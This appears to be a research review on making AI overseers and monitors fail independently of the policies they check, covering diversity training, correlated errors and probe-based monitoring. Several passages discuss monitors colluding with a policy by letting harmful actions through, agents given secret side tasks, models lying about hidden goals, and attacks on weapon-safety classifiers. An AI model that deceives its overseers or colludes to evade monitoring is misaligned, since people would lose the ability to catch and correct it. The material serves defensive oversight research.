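Labelled data often fit more than one rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the background alone. Separately trained neural networks all tend to learn the simpler rule, so every classifier in an ordinary ensemble may rely on the background.

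Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. It works in two stages:

1. Every head learns to classify the labelled photographs. On unlabelled photographs from the setting where the model will be used, which include some cows on sand, the loss penalises the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions. This is a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. An optional term keeps each head's mix of answers realistic, so that no head can simply call everything a cow.
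2. The developer labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. They first train one model in the usual way. They then train a second model on the same labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the models give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a photograph shows a cow, the penalty is

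−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Pagliardini and colleagues' penalty for agreement is 1.71 if both models are 90% sure that they see a cow, and 0.20 if the second is instead 90% sure that it sees a camel. The researchers also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable. Training the second model after the first suits oversight, since the first could be an existing policy.

The two methods reward different things. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand, and the first model goes by the background:

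| Second model's rule on the unlabelled photographs | Agreement with the first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Opposite of the background | 0% | 1 bit |
| Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

A second model that inverts the first one's answers still relies on the background. DivDis penalises inverting as heavily as copying. D-BAT's penalty would be lowest for the inverted rule, and only the requirement to fit the labelled photographs discourages the second model from learning it. If the second model can tell the labelled photographs from the unlabelled ones, it can follow the labels on the first set and invert the first model's answers on the other. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the sets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

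Both methods worked very well on data with a misleading shortcut:

| Task | Method | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour gave away the answer in training but not in testing | D-BAT | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Birds always photographed on a matching background in training (worst group) | DivDis | 34.8% | 82.4% |
| Tumour images from a hospital not seen in training | D-BAT | 80.3% | 93.1% |
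| Everyday objects in a new style of image | D-BAT | 50.4% | 51.1% |

For the birds, using a few labels to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the penalty was responsible for nearly all the improvement. For everyday objects, where no single shortcut dominated, the gain from D-BAT was within the margin of error.

The choice of unlabelled data also matters. In another test, Pagliardini and colleagues joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck, and either half alone was enough to predict the label in training. D-BAT's accuracy was 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures came from the test setting, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things. Guessing would score 50%. D-BAT can also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary image classification. With five categories, ensembles trained with D-BAT were right 91.2% of the time, compared with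 92% for independently trained ones.

These results are the best evidence that developers can train a model to rely on different features. Such training might benefit an overseer when the policy has learned a shortcut. For example, if the correct answers in the labelled data are also the longer ones, a judge may learn to prefer length. A second judge trained to disagree with the first on new answers might learn to recognise correctness instead.

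But Lee and colleagues note that their model's heads will not diverge if only one rule fits the labels. When a policy fails because a problem is too hard, there may be no other easy rule for the overseer to find. If the policy is already right on most of the unlabelled cases, a penalty for agreement will also push the overseer towards false alarms.

### Different internal features

A developer can penalise a new model for processing its inputs in the same way as an existing one, instead of comparing their outputs. *Exploring new ways* (2023) tests whether this also makes the models fail on different cases. The method uses linear regression to predict the new model's activations at an intermediate layer from the existing model's activations at an intermediate layer, and the penalty increases with the accuracy of the prediction.

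The penalty lowered the models' error consistency by only three to seven percentage points. Error consistency measures how often models are right or wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. This small reduction still made the ensemble slightly more accurate than one of independently trained models. *Exploring new ways* presents the result as a proof of concept and does not establish which new features the models learned.

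The indirect approach is limited for oversight because two models can process an input differently and still reach the same wrong answer. It also requires access to the other model's activations, which an outside developer may not have. Yunis (2026) found in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that a similar penalty helped with images but not with language modelling, so success on images does not guarantee success on text.

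### Parallel adapters in a language model

The most favourable result for language models comes from Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about 500 million parameters, and kept its weights fixed. Their method, ND-LoRA, sends each input through the model in several parallel streams. Each stream has its own *adapters*, small sets of trainable weights added to the fixed model, and a final component combines the streams into one output.

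As with a panel of judges, streams whose errors are less correlated are equivalent to a larger number of independent votes. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar therefore add a penalty meant to make the streams' internal features less correlated. They trained on 20 million tokens of text, which took about half an hour on one processor.

The main baseline was the same model with a single, larger adapter, so that both had about the same number of trainable parameters. Another baseline, ParScale, used parallel streams without separate adapters or the penalty. With two streams, the scores (higher is better) were:

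| Benchmark | What it tests | Single adapter | ParScale | ND-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, summaries | Detecting unfaithful summaries | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.481 |
| MemoTrap | Following instructions instead of completing a familiar phrase | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| TruthfulQA (MC2) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.403 | 0.412 | 0.442 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 0.188 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

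Across six hallucination benchmarks, the average gain was 14.6% when the researchers chose the best number of streams for each task. The best of three other methods they tested gained 4.1%. The largest gain was on HaluEval summaries, where using four streams raised the score from 0.400 to 0.502, a relative increase of 25.6%. The share of wrong answers fell by only about 17%. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no verdicts, so if its two kinds of case are equally common, a coin flip would score about 0.5, and the model improved only from worse than chance to roughly chance.

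With two streams, ND-LoRA was worse at factual recall, scoring lower than the single adapter on all four knowledge benchmarks. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar report almost no average loss on knowledge and general tasks, but scores on three of the four knowledge benchmarks were highest with a single stream. A developer who wants one overseer for all tasks cannot choose a different number of streams for each benchmark.

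It is also unclear how much of the gain came from difference. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar compared several versions with four streams and measured how similar the streams' features were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

| Version | Similarity of streams | Gain on hallucination benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel streams only (ParScale) | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| Separate adapters | 0.354 | 2.9% |
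| Separate adapters and penalty | 0.153 | 4.9% |
| Separate adapters in the attention layers only, and penalty | 0.411 | 12.8% |

Separate adapters and the penalty each made the streams less similar and improved the scores. But the version with by far the largest gain, 12.8%, had more similar streams than either version with adapters throughout the model. It combined attention-only adapters with the penalty. The comparison has no version with attention-only adapters and no penalty, so we cannot tell how much the penalty contributed to that gain.

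The penalty is an odd way to reward difference. It compares every feature in one stream with every feature in another, and it is lowest when matching features are perfectly correlated and all other pairs are uncorrelated. Two streams that reached this minimum would be identical. Adding the penalty did make the streams less similar in practice, but the reason is not clear from the formula.

To test whether difference caused the improvement, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar replaced some of one stream's activations in a trained model with those of another stream. Scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that such replacements create unusual activations, which could themselves lower scores.

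Even if the whole gain came from difference, the parts that differ would all belong to a single model. The streams share the same fixed weights, so any misconception stored there can affect every one of them. To test the method for oversight, a developer would have to train the streams to differ from a separate policy, then measure how many of that policy's errors the streams miss at a fixed false-alarm rate.

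## The case for a stronger overseer instead of a more different one

Training a model to differ from another usually makes it less accurate, so it helps only if the difference improves oversight more than the lost accuracy weakens it. Researchers who prefer to build stronger overseers argue that in large neural networks the gain and the loss roughly cancel, so adding a diversity objective complicates training without improving protection.

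Most of the evidence comes from ensembles, where diversity and accuracy are both easy to measure. In the ambiguity decomposition, an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus their diversity, so a diversity objective helps only if it raises diversity by more than it raises the members' average loss. The tradeoff is worse for an overseer that works alone, because it bears the whole loss of accuracy and benefits only if it catches more of the policy's errors.

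A stronger overseer makes fewer errors, so it has fewer to share with the model it checks. In the Django reviews described earlier, extra effort alone lowered the correlation between Claude's errors and the policy's.

### Opposite results in small and large networks

Random forests gave researchers good reason to expect diversity to help. A random forest combines many decision trees and restricts the data and features that each tree can use. These restrictions improve the forest even though they make each tree worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neural networks benefit in the same way, and its results changed that expectation.

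They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four networks of the same design. The training loss included a term that either rewarded or penalised diversity, at various strengths and by four different measures. They then compared the results with ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only through the randomness of training:

| Networks | Effect of the added term | Better than ordinary | No clear difference | Worse |
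|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rewards diversity | 66 of 85 | 7 | 12 |
| Small | Penalises diversity | 3 of 82 | 33 | 46 |
| Large | Rewards diversity | 14 of 134 | 38 | 82 |
| Large | Penalises diversity | 37 of 155 | 78 | 40 |

Rewarding diversity improved 78% of the small ensembles and harmed 61% of the large ones. Penalising diversity left about three-quarters of the large ensembles at least as good as before. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong one.

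ResNet-18, one of the designs counted as large, has about 11 million parameters, far fewer than any language model a developer would use as an overseer. The reversal also appeared when Abe and colleagues trained simple networks of four sizes on tabular data instead of images. Rewarding diversity helped the smallest and harmed the largest.

### Why the cost falls on correct answers

A large classifier is usually confident and usually right. On ImageNet, an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence, and about 95% of those were correct. When the ensemble is confident and correct, its members can differ only if at least one of them gets worse.

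Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 98%. If one drops by 20 points to 78%, the other can rise by only two points, so their average falls to 89% and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If both had started at 30%, one could have dropped to 10% while the other rose to 50%, and the average would not have changed. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions, so they can differ more without raising the ensemble's loss.

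A diversity objective would still help if it changed only the wrong predictions. Abe and colleagues checked whether it does by finding the test images on which the objective had made ensemble members differ most. An ordinary ensemble classified most of those images correctly. They point out that an objective that affected only errors would have to detect errors perfectly, and a developer who had a perfect error detector would not need another overseer.

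Two further tests support this explanation. Squared error doesn't cap predictions, so one ensemble member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error, rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This may be why negative correlation learning looked promising in earlier work on regression. Abe and colleagues also softened the training labels to make classifiers less confident, which reduced the harm from rewarding diversity but did not remove it.

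In their review of earlier methods, most of those that reward diversity on the training data alone brought little or no improvement in accuracy. Several that use extra data did better, including DivDis and D-BAT, which reward diversity on unlabelled examples. The result for large networks is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding difference everywhere than against rewarding it on well-chosen cases.

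There is also a problem with applying any of these results to oversight, because the experiments score average predictions rather than joint failures. Consider a policy that answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and an overseer that answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. With invented but plausible numbers, as shares of all questions:

| Overseer | Wrong | Wrong when the policy is wrong | Wrong when the policy is right |
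|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Trained to differ | 8% | 2% | 6% |

The overseer trained to differ is less accurate, but it lets through half as many errors. Researchers who measured only average accuracy would count it as a failure.

However, the overseer trained to differ also rejects six times as many correct answers. This side effect is expected if the pressure to differ falls mainly on answers that were already right. Making the normal overseer stricter might have halved the joint failures just as well. Only comparing the two overseers at the same false-alarm rate could settle this, and the ensemble experiments do not do so.

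### Choosing different models instead of training them to differ

Developers can also get diversity by combining models of different designs, which requires no special objective and no sacrifice in any member's accuracy. Abe and colleagues tested this approach by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. Each ensemble combined networks of similar accuracy, and they compared these ensembles with ones that repeated a single design.

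Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed designs did slightly better, but using better networks mattered far more. The best networks made very similar predictions whatever their design, and ensembles of them still beat more diverse ensembles of weaker networks. This held on both the usual test sets and unfamiliar images. With random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest performed best.

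A developer who picks a weaker model because it is different gives up the chance to use a stronger one, which Abe and colleagues call an opportunity cost. The advice to choose the strongest models is well supported for an ensemble that averages its members.

The same finding is less reassuring for an overseer, because if the strongest models make nearly identical predictions, they probably share many of their remaining errors. A stronger overseer makes fewer errors in total, but it may share a larger fraction of them with the model it checks.

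### Learner collusion

Some diversity is only apparent. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles trained on the loss

average member loss − β × diversity.

For squared error, β has the same role as λ in negative correlation learning. The networks train independently at β = 0 and jointly, as if they were one model, at β = 1.

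Joint training produced less accurate ensembles than independent training on ImageNet for all eight network designs, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 62.7% accuracy after joint training and 68.1% after independent training. Joint training should have had the advantage, because it minimises the quantity used to score the ensemble.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *learner collusion*, in which the members acquire biases that cancel when averaged. Suppose the target is 10 and two models have learned the same thing, so both would predict 9.5. Now add an offset c to one prediction and subtract it from the other:

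| Offset c | Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 and 9.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12.5 and 6.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 19.5 and −0.5 | 100.25 | 100 | 0.25 |

The two models look more and more diverse, although neither has learned anything new. At β = 1 the training loss is 0.25 in every row, so training doesn't push the offset back to zero. At β = 1.1 the loss is 0.25 − 0.1c², which falls without limit as the models move apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same can happen with other common losses whenever β is greater than 1.

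They looked for signs of collusion in ensembles trained on tabular regression problems. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's error. Subtracting each network's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed about half the diversity. The networks had also come to depend on each other. Dropping some of them at random greatly increased the error near β = 1 but made little difference at lower values of β. In the table, dropping one model at c = 3 would raise the error from 0.25 to either 6.25 or 12.25.

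Collusion would make an overseer useless. If the two models at c = 3 were a policy and its overseer, they would disagree by 6 on every question, whether or not the policy was right. No one could use that disagreement to find where the policy had failed, yet the pair would score highly on a measure of diversity.

Developers can avoid this failure by training the policy first and then freezing it, so it cannot shift to cancel the overseer's offset. Mild pressure to differ may still be useful, because collusion in the experiments usually appeared only as β approached 1, and some ensembles of small image networks had their lowest test loss at intermediate values of β.

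### Tests on language models

Language models might have been an exception to the pattern in image classifiers. Even a good model is often unsure which word comes next, so language models can disagree harmlessly on more of their predictions. Yunis tested this by training ensembles of small language models on simple stories and measuring their loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. Yunis trained the models one after another, which rules out the collusion that joint training allows.

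| Difference between the models' training | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random variation only | 7.68 |
| Negative correlation learning (three versions) | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| Penalty for similar internal features (five versions) | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Extra weight on words that earlier models got wrong (two versions) | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| Extra weight on words that earlier models were unsure of (two versions) | 7.65 |

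The uncertainty on these figures is between 0.01 and 0.05, and Yunis found no significant improvement from any method. One suggested reason negative correlation learning failed is that it encourages models to disagree even when the existing prediction is right, as in the image classifiers. Putting extra weight on errors avoids that problem but did not help either. Some of those errors may be impossible to learn from, because nothing in the text determines the next word.

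The penalty on internal features also failed, although it did make the models' features less similar. To see whether the models had learned different things, Yunis compared their gradients, which show how each example would change a model in further training. The gradients were as similar as in an ordinary ensemble, so training had satisfied the penalty without changing how the models behaved.

With images, the same penalty made both the features and the gradients less similar, and it improved accuracy. Yunis trained networks on ImageNet, then fitted a simple classifier to their features to sort images from another dataset into 100 categories. Accuracy was 29.8% with an ordinary ensemble and 35.7% with the penalty. A single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%, even though it had more parameters than the whole ensemble.

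A more direct method worked only on a toy problem. Yunis blocked each new network from using the most important directions in the weights of earlier ones. The toy problem's training images paired digits with vehicles, as in the D-BAT test. Ordinary networks used only the digit, but later networks in the sequence relied on the vehicle. On the larger image task, the method reached 30.4%, barely more than an ordinary ensemble, probably because the networks learned the same features in a rearranged form.

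The language models may have been too weak for the test to show whether they had learned different things. In the usual units, their loss of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). The ordinary ensemble did beat a single model three times as wide on Wikipedia, though it was slightly worse on new stories. Separate training runs therefore provided some useful variety, but the diversity objectives did not measurably add to it.

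### What shared training does to disagreement

Many overseers start from the same pretrained model as the policy, and so share most of its training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement this removes. They used *late branching*, in which two models share the first part of a training run and then continue separately, seeing the same remaining data in different orders. If the shared part is b out of a total of T, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with two fully separate runs, is approximately

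0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by the spread, which is how much averaging the models lowers their loss. Sharing the first 10% of training removes about 31% of the spread, and sharing the first half removes 63%. The formula predicts that sharing 90% would remove 82%, but they tested only up to 62.5%. The formula also fails at 100%, where it predicts that 14% of the spread remains even though two models that share all their training are identical.

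Training adapters makes models differ even less than updating all their weights does. When two models had shared 62.5% of their training, updating all their weights for the rest produced 25% to 38% of the spread expected from separate runs. Freezing the shared model and training two separate adapters produced only 9% to 18%. An overseer made by adding an adapter to the policy's base model may therefore start out very similar to the policy, though it could diverge more than these pairs did because it learns a different task from different data.

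Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then tried to restore the lost disagreement with a diversity penalty. The original model continued its normal training, and only the branch was rewarded for making different predictions. This is closer to oversight than most ensemble experiments, because one model adapts to another that takes no account of it. They ran the test at four sizes, with the following results in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

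| Parameters | Increase in spread | Increase in average member loss | Net gain for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 12.9 (2.72 times as much) | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| 6.5 million | 11.3 (2.55 times) | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 21.4 million | 9.3 (2.38 times) | 9.8 | −0.6 |
| 50.7 million | 8.3 (2.30 times) | 7.8 | 0.4 |

The penalty more than doubled the spread at every size, but it also raised the members' own loss, which offset between 93% and 106% of the increase. This is the clearest demonstration in language models that a diversity objective weakens the individual models about enough to cancel its benefit. The small net gains appeared only with a geometric average of the models' probabilities. With an ordinary average, the penalty made the pair worse at every size.

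Training the models separately worked far better than using the penalty. For the smallest model, the best penalty setting improved the pair's loss by about 0.9 thousandths of a bit. Two fully separate runs improved it by 22.8 thousandths, about 24 times as much, with almost no change in the average member's loss. This result supports giving models different origins at least as much as making them stronger.

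The original model trained normally, so nearly all the extra loss fell on the branch. At the smallest size, the branch's loss must have risen by about 24 thousandths of a bit, or 1.6%. A developer might accept that increase if the branch avoided more of the original model's worst errors. But the experiment measured average loss and did not count joint failures, so these figures don't show how the branch would perform as an overseer.

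### Whether diversity matters less as models grow

The image results suggest that diversity should matter less as models improve, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results for language models are more encouraging for ensembles. Across several model families, they split each model's avoidable loss into the spread, which averaging removes, and the shared loss, which remains because the ensemble's members have it in common. A tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 17% to 37% and the shared loss by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining avoidable loss, even though larger models disagree less.

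If both trends continue, several models will eventually beat one larger model that uses the same total compute. Most of the ensembles tested had not reached that point. In one comparison, a pair of 371-million-parameter models beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. But the pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on more data and used about the same total compute.

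The predicted crossover is very uncertain. For two DataDecide models, it falls between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters each if training compute is held fixed. For the Pythia family, with the amount of data fixed instead, it falls between about 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion. Many ensembles already beat single models on specialised text such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where the models disagreed more.

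This weakens the argument for using one larger model, especially on unfamiliar inputs. It gives little support to diversity objectives, since most of the variety in these ensembles came from separate training runs or different training recipes. Independently trained models also tend to disagree where disagreement is more useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models get larger, hard-to-predict tokens account for a growing share of the disagreement. A diversity objective, by contrast, can push models apart on inputs they already handle well.

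### One monitor trained on all the data

A single strong monitor may also be more practical than several different ones. Suppose a developer has several collections of harmful actions for training monitors, perhaps from different teams of testers. Training a separate monitor on each collection would make the monitors differ, but each would learn from only part of the data. A single monitor trained on all the collections would probably do about as well as the group, and it would need to read each of the policy's actions only once. The developer could use the freed compute for a larger model or for more reasoning per action.

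This matches general experience in machine learning, where using a stronger model usually helps more than combining several models, although combining them often brings a modest gain. The varied data is still valuable, but the argument is that one model can learn from all of it.

The argument assumes that the developer trusts the monitor to try to catch harmful actions. A monitor built from the same model as the policy might deliberately let some through, and more training examples might not prevent that. In that case, monitors built from other developers' models would offer some protection even if each were weaker, because they would be less likely to cooperate with the policy.

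## The case for different origins and different evidence

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that their language models gained far more from separate training runs than from a diversity penalty. This fits the third view, that overseers fail differently when they have different origins (such as separate pretraining or developers) or use different evidence.

The argument for different origins starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then uses far less data to turn the model into a judge or monitor. Two overseers fine-tuned from the same base model may fit every label they have seen and still make the same mistake on a new case, because their shared pretraining determines how they generalize from those labels. A diversity objective added during fine-tuning can do little to change that.

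The argument for different evidence is simpler. An overseer that reads only the policy's answer cannot use information missing from that answer, no matter how a developer trains the overseer.

### Reward models from different pretraining runs

For reward models, the claim about origins goes back to Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models at each size.

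The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they identified the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more on summaries that one of them had selected. The policy wrote 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and one reward model selected the one it scored highest. Selection raised the average score from that model from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and those from different runs gave them 2.35.

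Selection favours summaries that the selecting model overrates, so some of the apparent improvement is not real. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model confirmed 89% of the improvement, while models from other runs confirmed only 76%. This suggests that models from the same run shared more of the selecting model's errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues also averaged the scores of five reward models and used the result to select outputs. A larger reward model then compared each selected output with an ordinary one from the same policy. The selected output won this often:

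| Selected by | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five that differ in pretraining seed | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining helped more on both tasks, but differences in fine-tuning also helped. On dialogue, changing only the fine-tuning seed accounted for 2.6 of the 3.7 points gained. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the others, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate language model as the judge. The advantage of different pretraining over different fine-tuning remained significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

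All five members shared some errors, even though their pretraining differed. In the human preference data for dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the members' averaged score, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened to policies trained against three of the five members individually. In summarization, policies trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

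The reward models share these errors, so averaging could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards outputs unlike any in the reward models' training data, and that the reward models all extrapolate to these outputs in the same wrong way.

The pretraining and fine-tuning runs each varied only the random seed, which is a very small change. All five pretrained models learned from the same text, so models from separate developers might differ more. The experiment shows that repeating the same fine-tuning adds less variety than repeating pretraining, but it did not test fine-tuning on different data or for a different purpose.

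Later work confirms that a reward model's origin has a lasting effect on its preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained with identical data and settings on different base models still differed systematically in the values they favoured. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that the base model influences a reward model's preferences independently of its training data. But such differences do not necessarily lower an overseer's miss rate.

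### What a different developer adds

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. These are the errors that a verifier would accept if it solved the problem itself and compared answers.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched in a third of those cases. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% expected at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so not all of the excess agreement reflects similar training.

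Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how different characteristics affected agreement. The last row of this table adds up their separate coefficients for accuracy:

| Characteristic of the pair | Change with 71 models | Change with 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not included | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

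Different origins reduced agreement on both leaderboards, but among the 71 models, accuracy affected agreement about six times as much as the developer did. So if a company replaces its overseer with a more accurate one from another developer, the mistakes the new overseer shares with the model it checks may be more alike, although there should be fewer of them.

Models from different companies may also share origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

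Kohli's nine judges from seven developers, which were worth about two effective votes on RewardBench, did little better on three tests of inference. Two of the tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third asks which of two explanations is more plausible. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if its members made their errors independently:

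| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent voting would have achieved, and it never clearly beat its best member. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder than others, so shared difficulty explains only part of the gap.

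Changing how the votes were combined barely helped. Kohli tried one method that estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and another that weighted judges by their measured accuracy. Across these three tests and RewardBench, neither recovered more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to offset correlated errors, recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

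Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39 between developers and about 0.44 within them. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have provided 2.09, so the best judges' errors were more correlated than those of the panel as a whole.

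Some of these errors may come from the judges reading the question differently than people did. When all nine judges disagreed with the human majority, about half of their mistakes were calling something a contradiction when people had not. But Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six votes on the same tests, so ambiguous questions alone do not explain the low figure for models.

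Neither study counts how often both models accept the same false claim, which is closer to what matters for oversight. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and tried two kinds. Some families had only one model, which made the overall comparison unfair, so this table covers the three families with several:

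| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 8.4% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but it reduced joint failures with only one of them. That reduction was no longer significant when the researchers compared models of similar size. About half of the joint failures would have occurred even if the errors had been independent, so a modest fall in correlation has little effect on the total.

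Joint failures ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. A developer would therefore do better to measure a particular pair on the intended task than to rely on the models having different makers. But the models were judging fixed claims, and an overseer that reads a persuasive answer written by another model might share more of that model's errors.

### Overseers that see different evidence

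Suppose a policy sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth in exactly the same words. An overseer that reads only those words has to treat both cases alike. If it accepts the statement with probability *a*, it misses a share *a* of the lies and rejects a share 1 − *a* of the true statements, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing at random. Neither a stronger model nor a diversity objective can change this, but an overseer with another source of information might tell the cases apart.

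Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Telling FIBS*, using two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials as lies.

Most harmful actions leave visible traces, and probes that read a model's activations had only a small advantage over text monitors in detecting those actions. In one set of tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed AI agents to pursue a secret side task while doing ordinary work. Their best probe scored a harmful step higher than a harmless one 98.7% of the time, versus 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Separate scores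 cannot show whether a probe and a text monitor miss the same actions.

The overlap between two overseers' misses determines how much a developer gains by using both. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs, and the system rejects an output if either overseer does. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12%. If their false alarms are independent, the pair also rejects nearly 4% of correct outputs, so a fair comparison would let a single overseer reject 4% too.

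*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. It tested Anthropic's defences against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier was a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. Two others were separate language models of different sizes that read the conversation. Each system refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and the test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards.

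Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped the most attacks, substantially more than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The larger text classifier's scores were also less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. This is good evidence that overseers can complement each other by using different evidence.

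The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of difference from the effect of strength. The probe was more accurate on its own than the smaller text classifier, so it would probably have been the better partner anyway. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each pair on the test data, and they measured how scores correlated across all the attacks, not just the missed ones.

How a developer combines the overseers also matters. In Anthropic's production system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the text classifier. This saves compute, and the text classifier can correct the probe's false alarms and help with borderline cases, but it can't catch attacks that the probe scores low because it never receives them. The system still did well in testing, where about 198,000 attempts revealed one serious vulnerability.

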